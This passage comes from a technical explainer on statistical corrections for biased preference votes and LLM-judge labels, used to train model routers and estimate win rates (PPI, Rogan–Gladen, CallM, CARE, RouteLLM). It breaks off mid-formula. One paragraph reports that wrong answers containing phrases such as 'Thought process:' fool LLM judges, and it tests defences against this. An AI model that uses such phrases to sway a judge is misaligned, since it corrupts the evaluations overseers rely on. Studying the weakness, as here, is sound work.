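
Both terms are zero if p̂ is right or if μ̂1 and μ̂0 are both right. If all three estimates are slightly wrong, the errors multiply, and the product is usually smaller than the individual errors.

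Dividing by p̂ weakens this protection when gold-standard labels are rare. Suppose the true propensity score is 2% and μ̂1 is 0.2 too high. Estimating the propensity at 3% leaves an error of 0.07, while estimating it at 1% leaves an error of −0.2, as large as the original but in the opposite direction. Errors in μ̂0 matter much less. With a propensity estimate of 3%, an error of 0.1 in μ̂0 adds only 0.001.

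A developer who randomly chooses which queries go to experts knows p without estimating it. The average error of φ is then zero, no matter how poor the outcome regressions are. Random selection also guards against hidden selection. Zhang and colleagues split their queries at random, so the true propensity score in their experiment with 100 gold-standard labels was 2.2% for every query.

An estimate can be right on average and still be too noisy to use. Kennedy compares the DR-learner with an oracle regression, which uses the true nuisance functions to compute φ and regresses it on the queries. In large samples, the DR-learner is as accurate as the oracle if the products of the nuisance errors are small compared with the oracle's error. But the oracle also multiplies the noise in each gold-standard label by 50, so matching its accuracy may not be enough.

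Zhang and colleagues describe a stronger oracle, which is given both potential outcomes for every query. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also used that oracle, but left a constant factor in the error bound unspecified. The factor can matter a great deal. For the dosage questions, φ has about 14 times the variance of the difference between the two labels, if the labels' errors are unrelated.

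Nie and Wager prove a corresponding result for the R-learner, called the quasi-oracle property. The R-learner's error can shrink as fast as that of an oracle who knows γ and p, even if the developer learns those two functions more slowly than Δ. The proof requires overlap, penalised kernel regression for the final step, and errors in γ̂ and p̂ that shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that sixteen times as much data more than halves them. Zhang and colleagues used random forests and XGBoost, which the theorem does not cover.

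The R-learner is not doubly robust in the same sense. If p̂ is exact, an error in γ̂ does not bias the result, but an exact γ̂ does not fully compensate for an error in p̂. The remaining bias is often small. For example, if γ̂ were exact, mistaking a propensity score of 2% for 3% would shrink the estimated shift by 0.5%.

Both theorems describe what happens as the data grow, and neither gives the size of the error with 100 gold-standard labels. They also assume that the propensity score stays above a fixed positive number. If a developer keeps the same 100 labels and collects more and more votes, the score falls towards zero and the theorems no longer apply.

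Having many features also makes estimation harder. In Kennedy's theory, the error for a function of d features with s bounded derivatives shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/s)). With one feature and two derivatives, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data. With the 50 features that Zhang and colleagues used and still two derivatives, it takes 2^27 (about 134 million) times as much. To reach the rate n^(−1/4) with 50 features, the function would need 25 bounded derivatives.

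These are worst cases, and learning is much faster if Δ depends on only a few features or is close to linear. But even a linear model of 50 features has 51 coefficients, which leaves about two gold-standard labels per coefficient. Kennedy also simulated data with 500 features and 200 or 2,000 records. The DR-learner came closer to the oracle than subtraction did, but its errors were larger than in a simulation with one feature. Nearly every unit in those data had a 20–80% chance of treatment, so the results are weak evidence about a propensity of 2%.

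### When correction beats the gold labels alone

Correction helps only if Δ is easier to learn than ψ. Otherwise the developer could use the 100 gold-standard labels to learn ψ directly.

Suppose a medical service receives ten equally common types of query and has 10 gold-standard labels and 440 votes on each. ψ differs from type to type, but voters overrate the expensive model by exactly 0.5 on all of them. With the same noise as before, there are three ways to estimate ψ for each type:

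| Method | Standard error for each type |
|---|---|
| Average the 10 gold-standard labels | 0.13 |
| Correct the votes by a separate shift for each type | 0.13 |
| Correct the votes by one shared shift | 0.05 |

If each type gets its own shift, the average of its corrected votes equals the average of its 10 gold-standard labels, so the votes contribute nothing. A shared shift uses all 100 gold-standard labels to estimate the bias and the votes to estimate the differences between types. To reach 0.05 without votes, the developer would need 64 gold-standard labels per type, or 640 in total.

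Assuming a constant shift introduces an error if the shift varies. In this example, the gold-standard labels alone give a better estimate once the shifts typically differ from their average by more than about 0.12. The shifts for dosage and wellness questions, −0.5 and −0.05, each differ from their average by 0.225.

Kennedy describes a common belief among statisticians that treatment effects have a simpler structure than outcomes. For example, a person's blood pressure depends on many things, but a drug may lower it by about the same amount in most people.

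The argument is weaker for labels. Δ is ψ − η, so it can be simpler than ψ only if the votes follow much of the variation in ψ. Voters who reward headings equally on every topic, but otherwise notice the same differences as experts, would produce a nearly constant shift. But if voters always choose the longer answer and the expensive model always writes it, η is 1 for every query, so Δ is ψ − 1 and exactly as hard to learn as ψ. The votes then contain no information about which queries need the expensive model, and no correction can add it. Voters who miss medical errors cause a similar problem because their bias depends on the same details that determine ψ.

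Nie and Wager's simulations used 500 or 1,000 records and 6 or 12 features. The R-learner did especially well when the effect was simple but the nuisance functions were complicated. Subtraction did best when the outcomes in the two groups were unrelated, because estimating them together then had no advantage.

They also added an artificial effect to data from a study that had found no effect from calls encouraging people to vote. They used boosting, a flexible method, for the nuisance functions and compared two methods for estimating the effect. The mean squared error was 0.00047 with the lasso, a penalised linear regression, and 0.00123 with boosting. This suggests that a developer should consider a simpler method for Δ̂ than for predicting votes. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of model for the nuisance functions, the shift and the router in each experiment, which kept their comparison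 simple but may not make the best use of 100 gold-standard labels.

The developer can also give the final regression fewer features. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) uses the DR-learner to regress φ on a subset of the characteristics used in the nuisance functions. Similarly, the developer could predict votes from all 50 features but let the shift depend only on medical topic and the difference in answer length.

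Choosing between versions of Δ̂ is hard with so few gold labels. Nie and Wager compare methods by their R-loss on held-out data. In the voting study, the loss on about 23,000 held-out people was 0.1781 for the lasso and 0.1783 for boosting, even though the lasso's squared error was less than half of boosting's. For the dosage questions, an error of 0.23 in Δ̂ would raise the expected loss by only 0.001, while noise in the labels contributes about 0.43.

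### Lessons from trials and observational studies

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they have a small randomised trial and a large observational study. The trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a drug's effect. The observational study, like the plentiful but biased votes, gives a more precise estimate, but hidden confounding may bias it.

*Combining Incomplete Observational and Randomized Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) describes a method by Kallus and colleagues that learns the effect from observational data, then uses the trial to remove the bias. The method assumes that the bias has a simple parametric form, so a small trial can be enough to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues argue that such linear models may be inadequate for the shift between labels. They may be right, but a more flexible model needs more gold-standard labels, and a linear model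 with a few well-chosen features could still do better when there are only 100 of them.

Wu and Yang (2022), in *Integrative R-learner of heterogeneous treatment effects combining experimental and observational studies*, model the treatment effect together with the bias from hidden confounding. Their estimator is consistent without prior knowledge of that confounding, and in large samples it is at least as efficient as one that uses only the trial data. The corresponding guarantee for a router would be that, with enough data, training on votes and gold-standard labels together is never worse than training on gold-standard labels alone.

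Even with that guarantee, adding the votes might not help when there are only 100 gold-standard labels, because the error in estimating the bias can outweigh the precision gained from the extra data. The two-step algorithm also has no way to reduce the influence of the votes when Δ̂ is uncertain. A developer could add one by giving the pseudo-gold labels less weight and choosing the weight at which the router best predicts held-out gold-standard labels. A weight of zero would reproduce the router trained on gold-standard labels alone.

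### Discarding votes outside the overlap

For queries with votes but no gold-standard labels, Zhang and colleagues propose discarding the votes, an idea they have not yet tested. The developer would:

1. Estimate the density ratio f_Q / f_Q′ and define the overlap region as the queries for which it is neither very large nor very small.
2. Rescale the gold-standard gains and estimate Δ using only records in that region.
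3. Train the router on all the gold-standard labels and on the corrected votes from the overlap region.

The ratio is a better guide than the propensity score, which can be low everywhere because experts graded few queries. With 100 gold-standard labels and 4,400 votes, accepting ratios from 0.2 to 5 means accepting propensity scores from about 0.5% to 10%. If the two datasets had the same mix of queries, discarding every vote with a score below 5% would remove all of them.

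A developer could instead keep the votes and put a lower limit on p̂, as Nie and Wager did for the U-learner. For the DR-learner, raising p̂ from 2% to 5% would make the estimate less noisy, because the multiplier on gold-standard residuals would fall from 50 to 20. It would also make the estimate more biased, because 60% of any error in μ̂1 would remain uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the R-learner may be more robust than the DR-learner when propensity scores are extreme.

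Discarding votes requires the developer to choose the limits and to estimate a density ratio over 50 features, which is hard with only 100 gold-standard queries. The router must still handle queries outside the region. If every gold-standard label were on a unit conversion, the developer would discard the votes on both dosage and wellness questions, and the router would have to extrapolate from the conversions. Removing the dosage votes might help, since they overstate the expensive model's advantage by 0.5, but removing the wellness votes would lose useful information, since they overstate it by only 0.05. The developer could not tell these cases apart without getting gold-standard labels for some of the discarded queries.

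## Statistical corrections of average scores, with and without gold labels

To find out which of two models is better overall, a developer only needs to estimate the share of comparisons that the first model would win if experts judged them all, not Δ for every query. This takes far fewer gold-standard labels than estimating a shift function, and some methods attempt it with none.

The arithmetic is simplest when there are no ties and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Let θ be the first model's win rate under gold-standard evaluation, and let p now be its win rate according to the judge.

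### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose an LLM judge compares two models' answers to 10,000 queries, and the first model wins 62% of the comparisons. Experts and the judge then both label 200 other queries, drawn at random from the same traffic. On these 200, the first model wins 64% according to the judge and 55% according to the experts. The judge overstates the win rate by 9 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

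This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues published in 2023. Developers can also build the same correction into a training loss. In symbols, with r for an expert's label and y for the judge's, the estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ + average of (r − y) over the gold sample.

The second term estimates the average of Δ, here −0.09. PPI requires only that the gold items be a random sample of the same population, with no assumptions about how or why the judge errs.

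The variance of the estimate has one part for each sample:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/m + Var(r − y)/n,

where m is the number of queries with only a judge label (10,000) and n the number with both labels (200). The second part depends on how often the two labels differ. Suppose the 200 gold items divide as follows:

| | Judge: win | Judge: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: win | 96 | 14 | 110 |
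| Experts: loss | 32 | 58 | 90 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The labels differ on 46 items, so r − y has a variance of 0.23 − 0.09² ≈ 0.22. The gold sample contributes 47 times as much variance as the 10,000 judge labels. The standard error is 3.4 points. Increasing the number of judge labels to a million would reduce it only to 3.3 points, whereas adding 600 gold labels would halve it.

The experts' labels alone have a standard error of 3.5 points, so PPI adds almost no precision, even though the judge agrees with the experts 77% of the time. When two models are nearly even, the variance of the experts' labels is about 0.25, and the variance of r − y is roughly the rate of disagreement. If a judge disagrees with the experts on more than about a quarter of the items, PPI is therefore less precise than the gold labels alone, unless nearly all the disagreements go one way. The judges that Szymanski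 and colleagues tested disagreed with dietitians and psychologists on about a third of the items.

A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = r̄ + λ(p̂ − p̂_gold).

Here r̄ is the experts' win rate on the gold sample, and p̂_gold is the judge's win rate on the same items. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. In the example, the variance is lowest when λ is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 0.55 + 0.54 × (0.62 − 0.64), or about 53.9%, with a standard error of 3.0 points.

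Even with the best λ, the gold sample limits how precise the corrected average can be. According to a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, unlimited judge labels reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judge and gold labels. Here ρ² is 0.29, so adding judge labels can help no more than adding 80 gold labels. Judge labels could help as much as doubling the gold sample only if ρ were at least 0.71.

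*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) illustrates this limit on a benchmark of shopping searches, where the goal was to estimate the share of relevant products among the first four results. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 searches cost $946 and lowered it to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-labelled searches would have. The standard error was nearly the same with only 3,000 judged searches, so most of the spending barely improved the precision. Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model, and a better judge would raise ρ².

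A small gold sample can still be enough to rank systems. Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels to rank three versions of a live search system. An experiment on real customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older method starts from the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. Let q1 be its accuracy on comparisons that the first model truly wins and q0 its accuracy on those it truly loses. The judge's reported win rate combines the true wins it recognises with the true losses it mistakes for wins:

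p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If p is 0.62 and an earlier study of the judge found q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.65, the corrected win rate is 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.54.

The correction divides by Youden's index J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A J of 0.5 therefore doubles every error in the numerator.

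PPI assumes that the judge's average bias is the same in the gold sample as in the rest of the data. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes only that the judge's two error rates are the same, so the proportion of wins may differ. Suppose the gold labels come from an earlier comparison in which the first model truly won 80% of the time. With the same error rates, the judge would have reported 75%, which is 5 points too low. In the new comparison, where θ is 0.54, it reports 62%, which is 8 points too high. PPI would therefore add 5 points when it should subtract 8, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 54%.

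When the gold sample is random, PPI is the better of the two methods. The table shows each method applied to the 200 gold items above, with error rates estimated from the same items (q1 = 0.873 and q0 = 0.644).

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels alone | 62.0% | 0.5 points, ignoring the bias |
| Expert labels alone | 55.0% | 3.5 points |
| PPI | 53.0% | 3.4 points |
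| PPI++ | 53.9% | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 51.1% | 5.6 points |

The error rates here differ from 0.85 and 0.65 by less than 2.5 points, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate has moved from 54% to 51%. It is also less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than PPI for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ and joint maximum-likelihood estimation of θ, q1 and q0 both reach the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve without further assumptions.

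The simulations in the paper used 2,000 items, with gold labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only about 20 gold labels, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased.

The same paper tests the methods on Arena votes, which it treats as the gold standard. It uses three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 each judged all three sets. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes for the correction and repeated this for 1,000 splits. For three of the six pairings of judge and dataset, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96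 points for Rogan–Gladen.

The 41 to 49 sampled votes alone would have given a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The correction removed the judges' bias, but the judge labels seem to have added no precision. Both judges were weak predictors of the votes, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

When judges give ratings instead of verdicts, as they often do, a single λ may not be enough. If answers rated 1, 2 and 3 have average gold scores of 1, 2 and 9, no single multiplier fits all three ratings. A developer can instead replace each rating with the average gold score of the answers that received it, then use the gold sample to correct any remaining bias. In the paper's simulations of such cases, all the corrected intervals were valid, but this method and smooth curves gave the narrowest ones.

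### Error rates borrowed from another model

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, so a developer could measure them on one model's answers and reuse them for every later model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read the models' reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The paper estimated the corrections on a third of the questions. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

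| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate gold samples | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

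Gemma is the better model, but the judge ranked Qwen first, and applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because the correction assumed the 98.8% rate for Gemma too, it counted too many of the rejected answers as incorrect and produced a very low estimate of Gemma's accuracy.

With shared error rates, q0 cancels out of the difference between the models, which becomes (p_A − p_B)/J. J was about 0.38 for Qwen, so the correction multiplied the judge's 12.7-point gap by 2.6. As long as J is positive, the correction cannot reverse a wrong ranking. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ has the same limitation, because it reduces to the same formula if the developer shares one gold sample between models and chooses λ to remove the bias.

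PPI++ with separate samples found the right ranking with the same total number of gold labels, but its interval did not contain the true difference. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to almost the same estimate (+13.7 points). This suggests that the error came mainly from the gold sample, where Gemma 3 may have done unusually well. When a judge is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the gold labels, so their sampling error carries over to its estimate.

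Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction when the two values differ. This check would have revealed the problem in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, but not a smaller one in mathematics. There, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind (3.0 to 15.6), although the models were almost exactly tied.

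### A correct average can hide wrong groups

PPI recovers the average of Δ, which is enough to rank two models overall, but a router needs the conditional shift. Suppose the first model's answer is longer on half the queries in the PPI example. The judge overstates that model's win rate by 20 points on those queries and understates it by 2 points on the rest. Subtracting the average of 9 points from both groups gives the right overall rate, but leaves the estimate 11 points too high for the first group and 11 points too low for the second.

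The developer could apply PPI to each group separately if the gold sample is large enough. The standard error is about 4.8 points with 100 gold labels per group, but rises to about 10.6 with ten groups of 20 labels each. Real groups also overlap. One comparison may involve a long answer, a medical question and a model from the judge's own family, so correcting for length can disturb an earlier correction for model family.

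### Multicalibration

Many judges can give a confidence level instead of only a verdict. A judge is calibrated if the first answer wins about 70% of the comparisons in which the judge gives it a 70% chance of winning, and likewise at every other confidence level. Multicalibration requires this within each of many overlapping groups. The requirement applies to each confidence band separately within a group, because overconfidence in one band could otherwise cancel underconfidence in another.

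*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to biases of LLM judges. For a group g, it defines the bias as the largest value, over all confidence bands, of

| average of (Y − f) among comparisons in the group and the band |,

where Y is 1 if a person preferred the first answer and f is the judge's confidence in that answer. Y − f is the gap between a reference label and the judge's score, so multicalibration limits the average shift in every group and band.

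A typical algorithm looks for a group and band where the labels and the confidences differ, moves those confidences towards the labels, and searches again until no gap exceeds a tolerance. To find groups that nobody has named, CallM gives the algorithm the judge's confidence and a list of numbers representing how the two answers differ. If these numbers reveal neither who belongs to a group nor how the judge errs on it, the bias in that group can remain. If the developer names the group, its bias in any band is at most

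α × τ / P.

P is the share of all comparisons that fall in both the group and the band, α is the tolerance, and τ is a measure of noise that grows with the square root of the group's size. Suppose α is 0.01, the judge is about 70% confident on average, and a fifth of each group falls in the band. The limit is then about 7 points for a group containing 10% of all comparisons and about 23 points for a group containing 1%, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups.

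The researchers tested CallM on five datasets, using the open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They measured bias by answer order, answer length and model family. Compared with the raw judge, CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best of four other methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the error further on every dataset, and nearly halved the remaining length error on the largest dataset.

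The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset. An increase is expected, because a well-calibrated correction changes a verdict only when the other answer is more likely to win. For example, if CallM reverses 10% of the verdicts with an average confidence of 65%, it will be right on 65% of them, while the original judge was right on 35%. Overall accuracy then rises by 3 points.

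CallM learned from human labels, which most of the competing methods did not use, so part of its advantage comes from having more information. It is fairer to compare it with methods that use the same labels to fit a single correction for all comparisons, and CallM beat those in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. But it had plenty of labels on four of the five datasets, which had between 3,000 and 74,000 comparisons. On the fifth, which had 709, the errors for order and family bias were still 12–13% after correction.

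The labels also determine what CallM corrects towards. Two of the datasets consist of votes by ordinary users. If those users overrate long answers, a judge calibrated to their votes will overrate them too, and its measured length bias will still be zero. For the medical router, this calibration would bring the judge closer to the voters' η, but the developer wants ψ.

### Several judges and no gold labels

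If a developer has several judges, their agreement gives some information about their accuracy. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene built a model on this in 1979. It treats the correct label of each item as unknown, gives each rater their own error rates, and assumes that raters make mistakes independently given the correct label. The model is fitted by alternately estimating the labels from the error rates and the error rates from the labels.

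A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that wins and losses are equally common and that each of three judges is equally accurate on both. If judges A and B have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The developer has measured all three accuracies without gold labels, assuming only that the errors are independent and that the judges do better than chance.

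But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the judges are looking for quality. Suppose that A picks the longer answer 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, each independently, and that length has nothing to do with quality. Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, and the model again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, although all three judges are right only half the time. The accuracies are what statisticians call "not identified", because the judges' labels have the same distribution here as when the judges really are judging quality, and no analysis of those labels alone, however many there are, can distinguish the two cases.

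The same problem remains in a richer model. Suppose judge i gives a score of

a_i × Q + b_i × C + noise,

where Q is the answer's quality and C is something else that sways the judges, such as length. If Q and C are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between two judges' scores is a_i a_j + b_i b_j. Swapping the names Q and C changes none of these sums, so the covariances cannot show which factor is quality. Some mixtures of the two factors fit equally well. And if every judge rewards length in the same proportion to quality, only the combination Q + kC appears in the scores, and there is no sign of a second factor at all.

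### What CARE assumes

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) use further assumptions to try to separate quality from hidden factors. They first examine which judges' scores move together, then divide these dependencies into a sparse part, for links between particular judges, and a part that a few hidden factors shared by many judges can explain.

One version, CARE-SVD, is for continuous scores. It assumes that the hidden factors influence the judges in clearly distinct patterns and with different strengths, which rules out the mixtures. It then takes the strongest factor to be quality, on the reasoning that all judges respond to quality, whereas other influences are weaker or affect only some judges.

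The other version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no labels and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses three-way patterns in the scores to recover those factors. It still needs the strongest shared pattern to identify which hidden state means "good".

In the example where three judges respond only to length, the strongest factor is length, so CARE would identify it as quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. They suggest either choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly or checking the factors against a small set of human ratings. The first alternative would also select length here, so detecting the mistake would require human ratings or other outside evidence.

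How well the assumption works in practice is an empirical question. Zhao and colleagues combined 11 to 20 small language models and measured agreement with reference labels on six datasets of classifications or preferences:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
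| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene did about 15 points worse than a plain majority vote on both PKU datasets. Shared errors could explain this, because it gives more weight to judges that agree, even when they make the same mistakes.

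CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did not. On SHP, CARE-SVD was 15 points behind CARE-Tensor and worse than every other method tested. A developer without gold labels cannot measure which version does better on a new dataset.

CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of six further datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote among ratings. The improvement over averaging the judges' scores on the same dataset is about 9%.

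A separate test used answers that were all wrong but contained phrases known to fool LLM judges. When the phrase was "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67% of the answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. When it was "Solution", the majority vote accepted 56% and CARE-Tensor 37%. CARE-Tensor can remove some errors that many judges share, but how many it removes varies even between similar phrases.

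### Bounds on the judge's errors

A developer who can't make a full gold-standard correction can still use limited knowledge of the judge to bound the true win rate, θ. Suppose they know only that the judge recognises 83–90% of true wins and mistakes 30–42% of true losses for wins. If the reported win rate is 62%, the formula for θ gives a true win rate between 42% and 60%. Tighter bounds on the judge's two rates would narrow this range.

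*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such bounds into a maximum-likelihood estimate. The likelihood is the probability of all the observed labels, given θ and the judge's rates q1 and q0. An item that both the experts and the judge label a win has probability θq1, and the other three combinations have similar formulas. An item with only a judge label has probability p or 1 − p, depending on the label. The method estimates θ, q1 and q0 together by finding the values that make the data most probable, with q1 and q0 restricted to set intervals.

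By default, the researchers derive these intervals from the gold labels. For each error rate, they take the range that contains the true value with 75% probability, given only the labels. The 200 gold items from the earlier example give roughly the bounds above. More gold labels would narrow the intervals.

Bounds on the judge's error rates reduce the variance of the estimate but can bias it. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the standard error in the example would fall from 3.0 points with PPI++ to 0.9. But if they set the share of true losses that the judge labels as wins 5 points too high, the estimate would end up about 4 points too low, and collecting more labels of both kinds would not remove this bias. At this sample size, PPI++ has the lower squared error once that share is wrong by more than about 3.5 points. With larger samples, PPI++ would have the lower squared error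 even if the mistake were smaller.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounded estimate had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than PPI++ and similar methods, about the same improvement as 10% more gold labels would give. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when gold labels were scarce. The first gain is understandably modest, since the bounds come from the same gold labels that already enter the likelihood. Bounds from an earlier task would add new information, but they could be wrong for the new task. In biology, Fiedler found that the judge's error rates on one model's answers did not hold for the other's.

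## Training experiments with routers

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a router trained on a mixture of labels. The router estimates the probability that a person would prefer the strong model's answer. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, added either benchmark questions with known answers or verdicts from an LLM judge, and treated every label alike. Zhang and colleagues later used this kind of pooling as the baseline for *Meta-Router*.

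### Pooled labels in RouteLLM

On average, each pair of models accounted for fewer than 0.1% of the Arena comparisons, too few to train a router for one particular pair. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their leaderboard scores. They treated any vote between a model from the top two tiers and a model from the third as a comparison of "strong" with "weak". After setting aside 5,000 votes for validation and removing very short prompts, they had about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models.

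The researchers tested two additions to the votes separately. The first was about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They checked the strong and the weak model's choices against the correct answers and recorded a win, a loss or a tie for each question. The second was a set of about 120,000 queries on which GPT-4 compared its own answers with those of the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, which cost around $700 in total. They then trained the router to maximize the sum of log P(label | query) over all the data, giving a verified answer the same weight as a vote.

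A router's score is the share of the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 that it recovers, averaged over rates of GPT-4 use from 10% to 100% of queries. A router that chooses at random scores about half. The table gives the range of scores for four types of router, from a simple similarity-weighted ranking to a fine-tuned language model.

| Test | Votes only | With added labels | Added labels |
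|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, open-ended questions | 0.39–0.61 | 0.68–0.80 | 120,000 judge verdicts |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.47–0.52 | 0.57–0.60 | 1,500 verified answers |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.44–0.48 | 0.53–0.62 | 120,000 judge verdicts |

Trained on crowd votes alone, the routers did no better than chance on the mathematics problems and hardly better on MMLU. Every router improved when labels from an LLM judge were added. An LLM judge also scored the MT-Bench answers, so part of the improvement on that benchmark may come from training and testing on the same kind of label. The mathematics result is more informative because those problems have known answers. The judge's labels evidently contained some information about which problems need the stronger model.

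Gold-standard labels clearly helped on MMLU, although they were only about 2% of all labels. In the earlier calculation, a similar share (100 among 4,400 votes) barely moved the pooled estimate. Pooling removes only a share p of the bias, where p is the share of gold-standard labels among similar queries. In the earlier calculation, p was about 2% for every kind of query, but it can be much higher for multiple-choice exam questions, because few Arena visitors type them in. If the data contained 1,500 verified answers and 300 votes on such questions, pooling would remove 83% of the bias on them.

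Ong and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to coverage. They computed how similar each benchmark's questions were to the training data, and routers did better where the similarity was higher. Their experiment therefore shows that added labels help on queries the votes don't cover. It doesn't test whether pooling corrects biased votes.

The routers also worked on models absent from the training data. Without retraining, they recovered an average of 0.66 to 0.77 of the performance gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and 0.67 to 0.77 of the gap between two sizes of Llama 3.1. This suggests that the routers had learned which queries are hard for weaker models in general, and that treating many pairs of models as one pair therefore did less damage than it might have.

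### The HealthBench experiment

To compare correction with pooling, Zhang and colleagues needed a dataset in which both kinds of label covered the same kinds of query. They used the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, whose rubrics come from 262 physicians in 60 countries. An expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a cheap one, Gemma 3 12B, both answered every query.

GPT-5-mini produced the gold-standard label by scoring each answer separately against the physicians' rubric, with an ideal answer for reference, and the preference label by comparing the two answers without the rubric. After rescaling, the two gains differed by an average of −0.47, which means that GPT-5-mini overrated Gemini's advantage when it had no rubric.

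In each repetition, they set aside 500 random queries for testing and kept the gold-standard label on 100, 500 or 1,000 of the others. The remaining training queries kept only their preference label. They compared seven routers:

| Router | Training labels |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Gold-standard labels on all 4,500 training queries |
| Gold only | The 100, 500 or 1,000 gold-standard labels |
| Preference only | The preference labels |
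| Pooled | Both kinds, treated alike |
| Meta-router with the R-learner | Gold-standard and corrected preference labels |
| Meta-router with the DR-learner | Gold-standard and corrected preference labels |
| Random | None |

All the trained routers used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their input was 50 numbers representing the query's text. The oracle also had to predict the gain from those numbers, so its imperfect performance is a realistic upper limit for the other routers. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times with new random splits and averaged the results.

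### Efficiency gain

A router can always raise quality by using the expensive model more often, so a fair comparison holds the usage rate fixed. For each rate, Zhang and colleagues added up the gold-standard gains r of the test queries that the router sent to the expensive model. They subtracted the total for a random router with the same usage rate and divided by the 500 test queries. They call the result the efficiency gain. If u is the share of queries sent to the expensive model, it works out to

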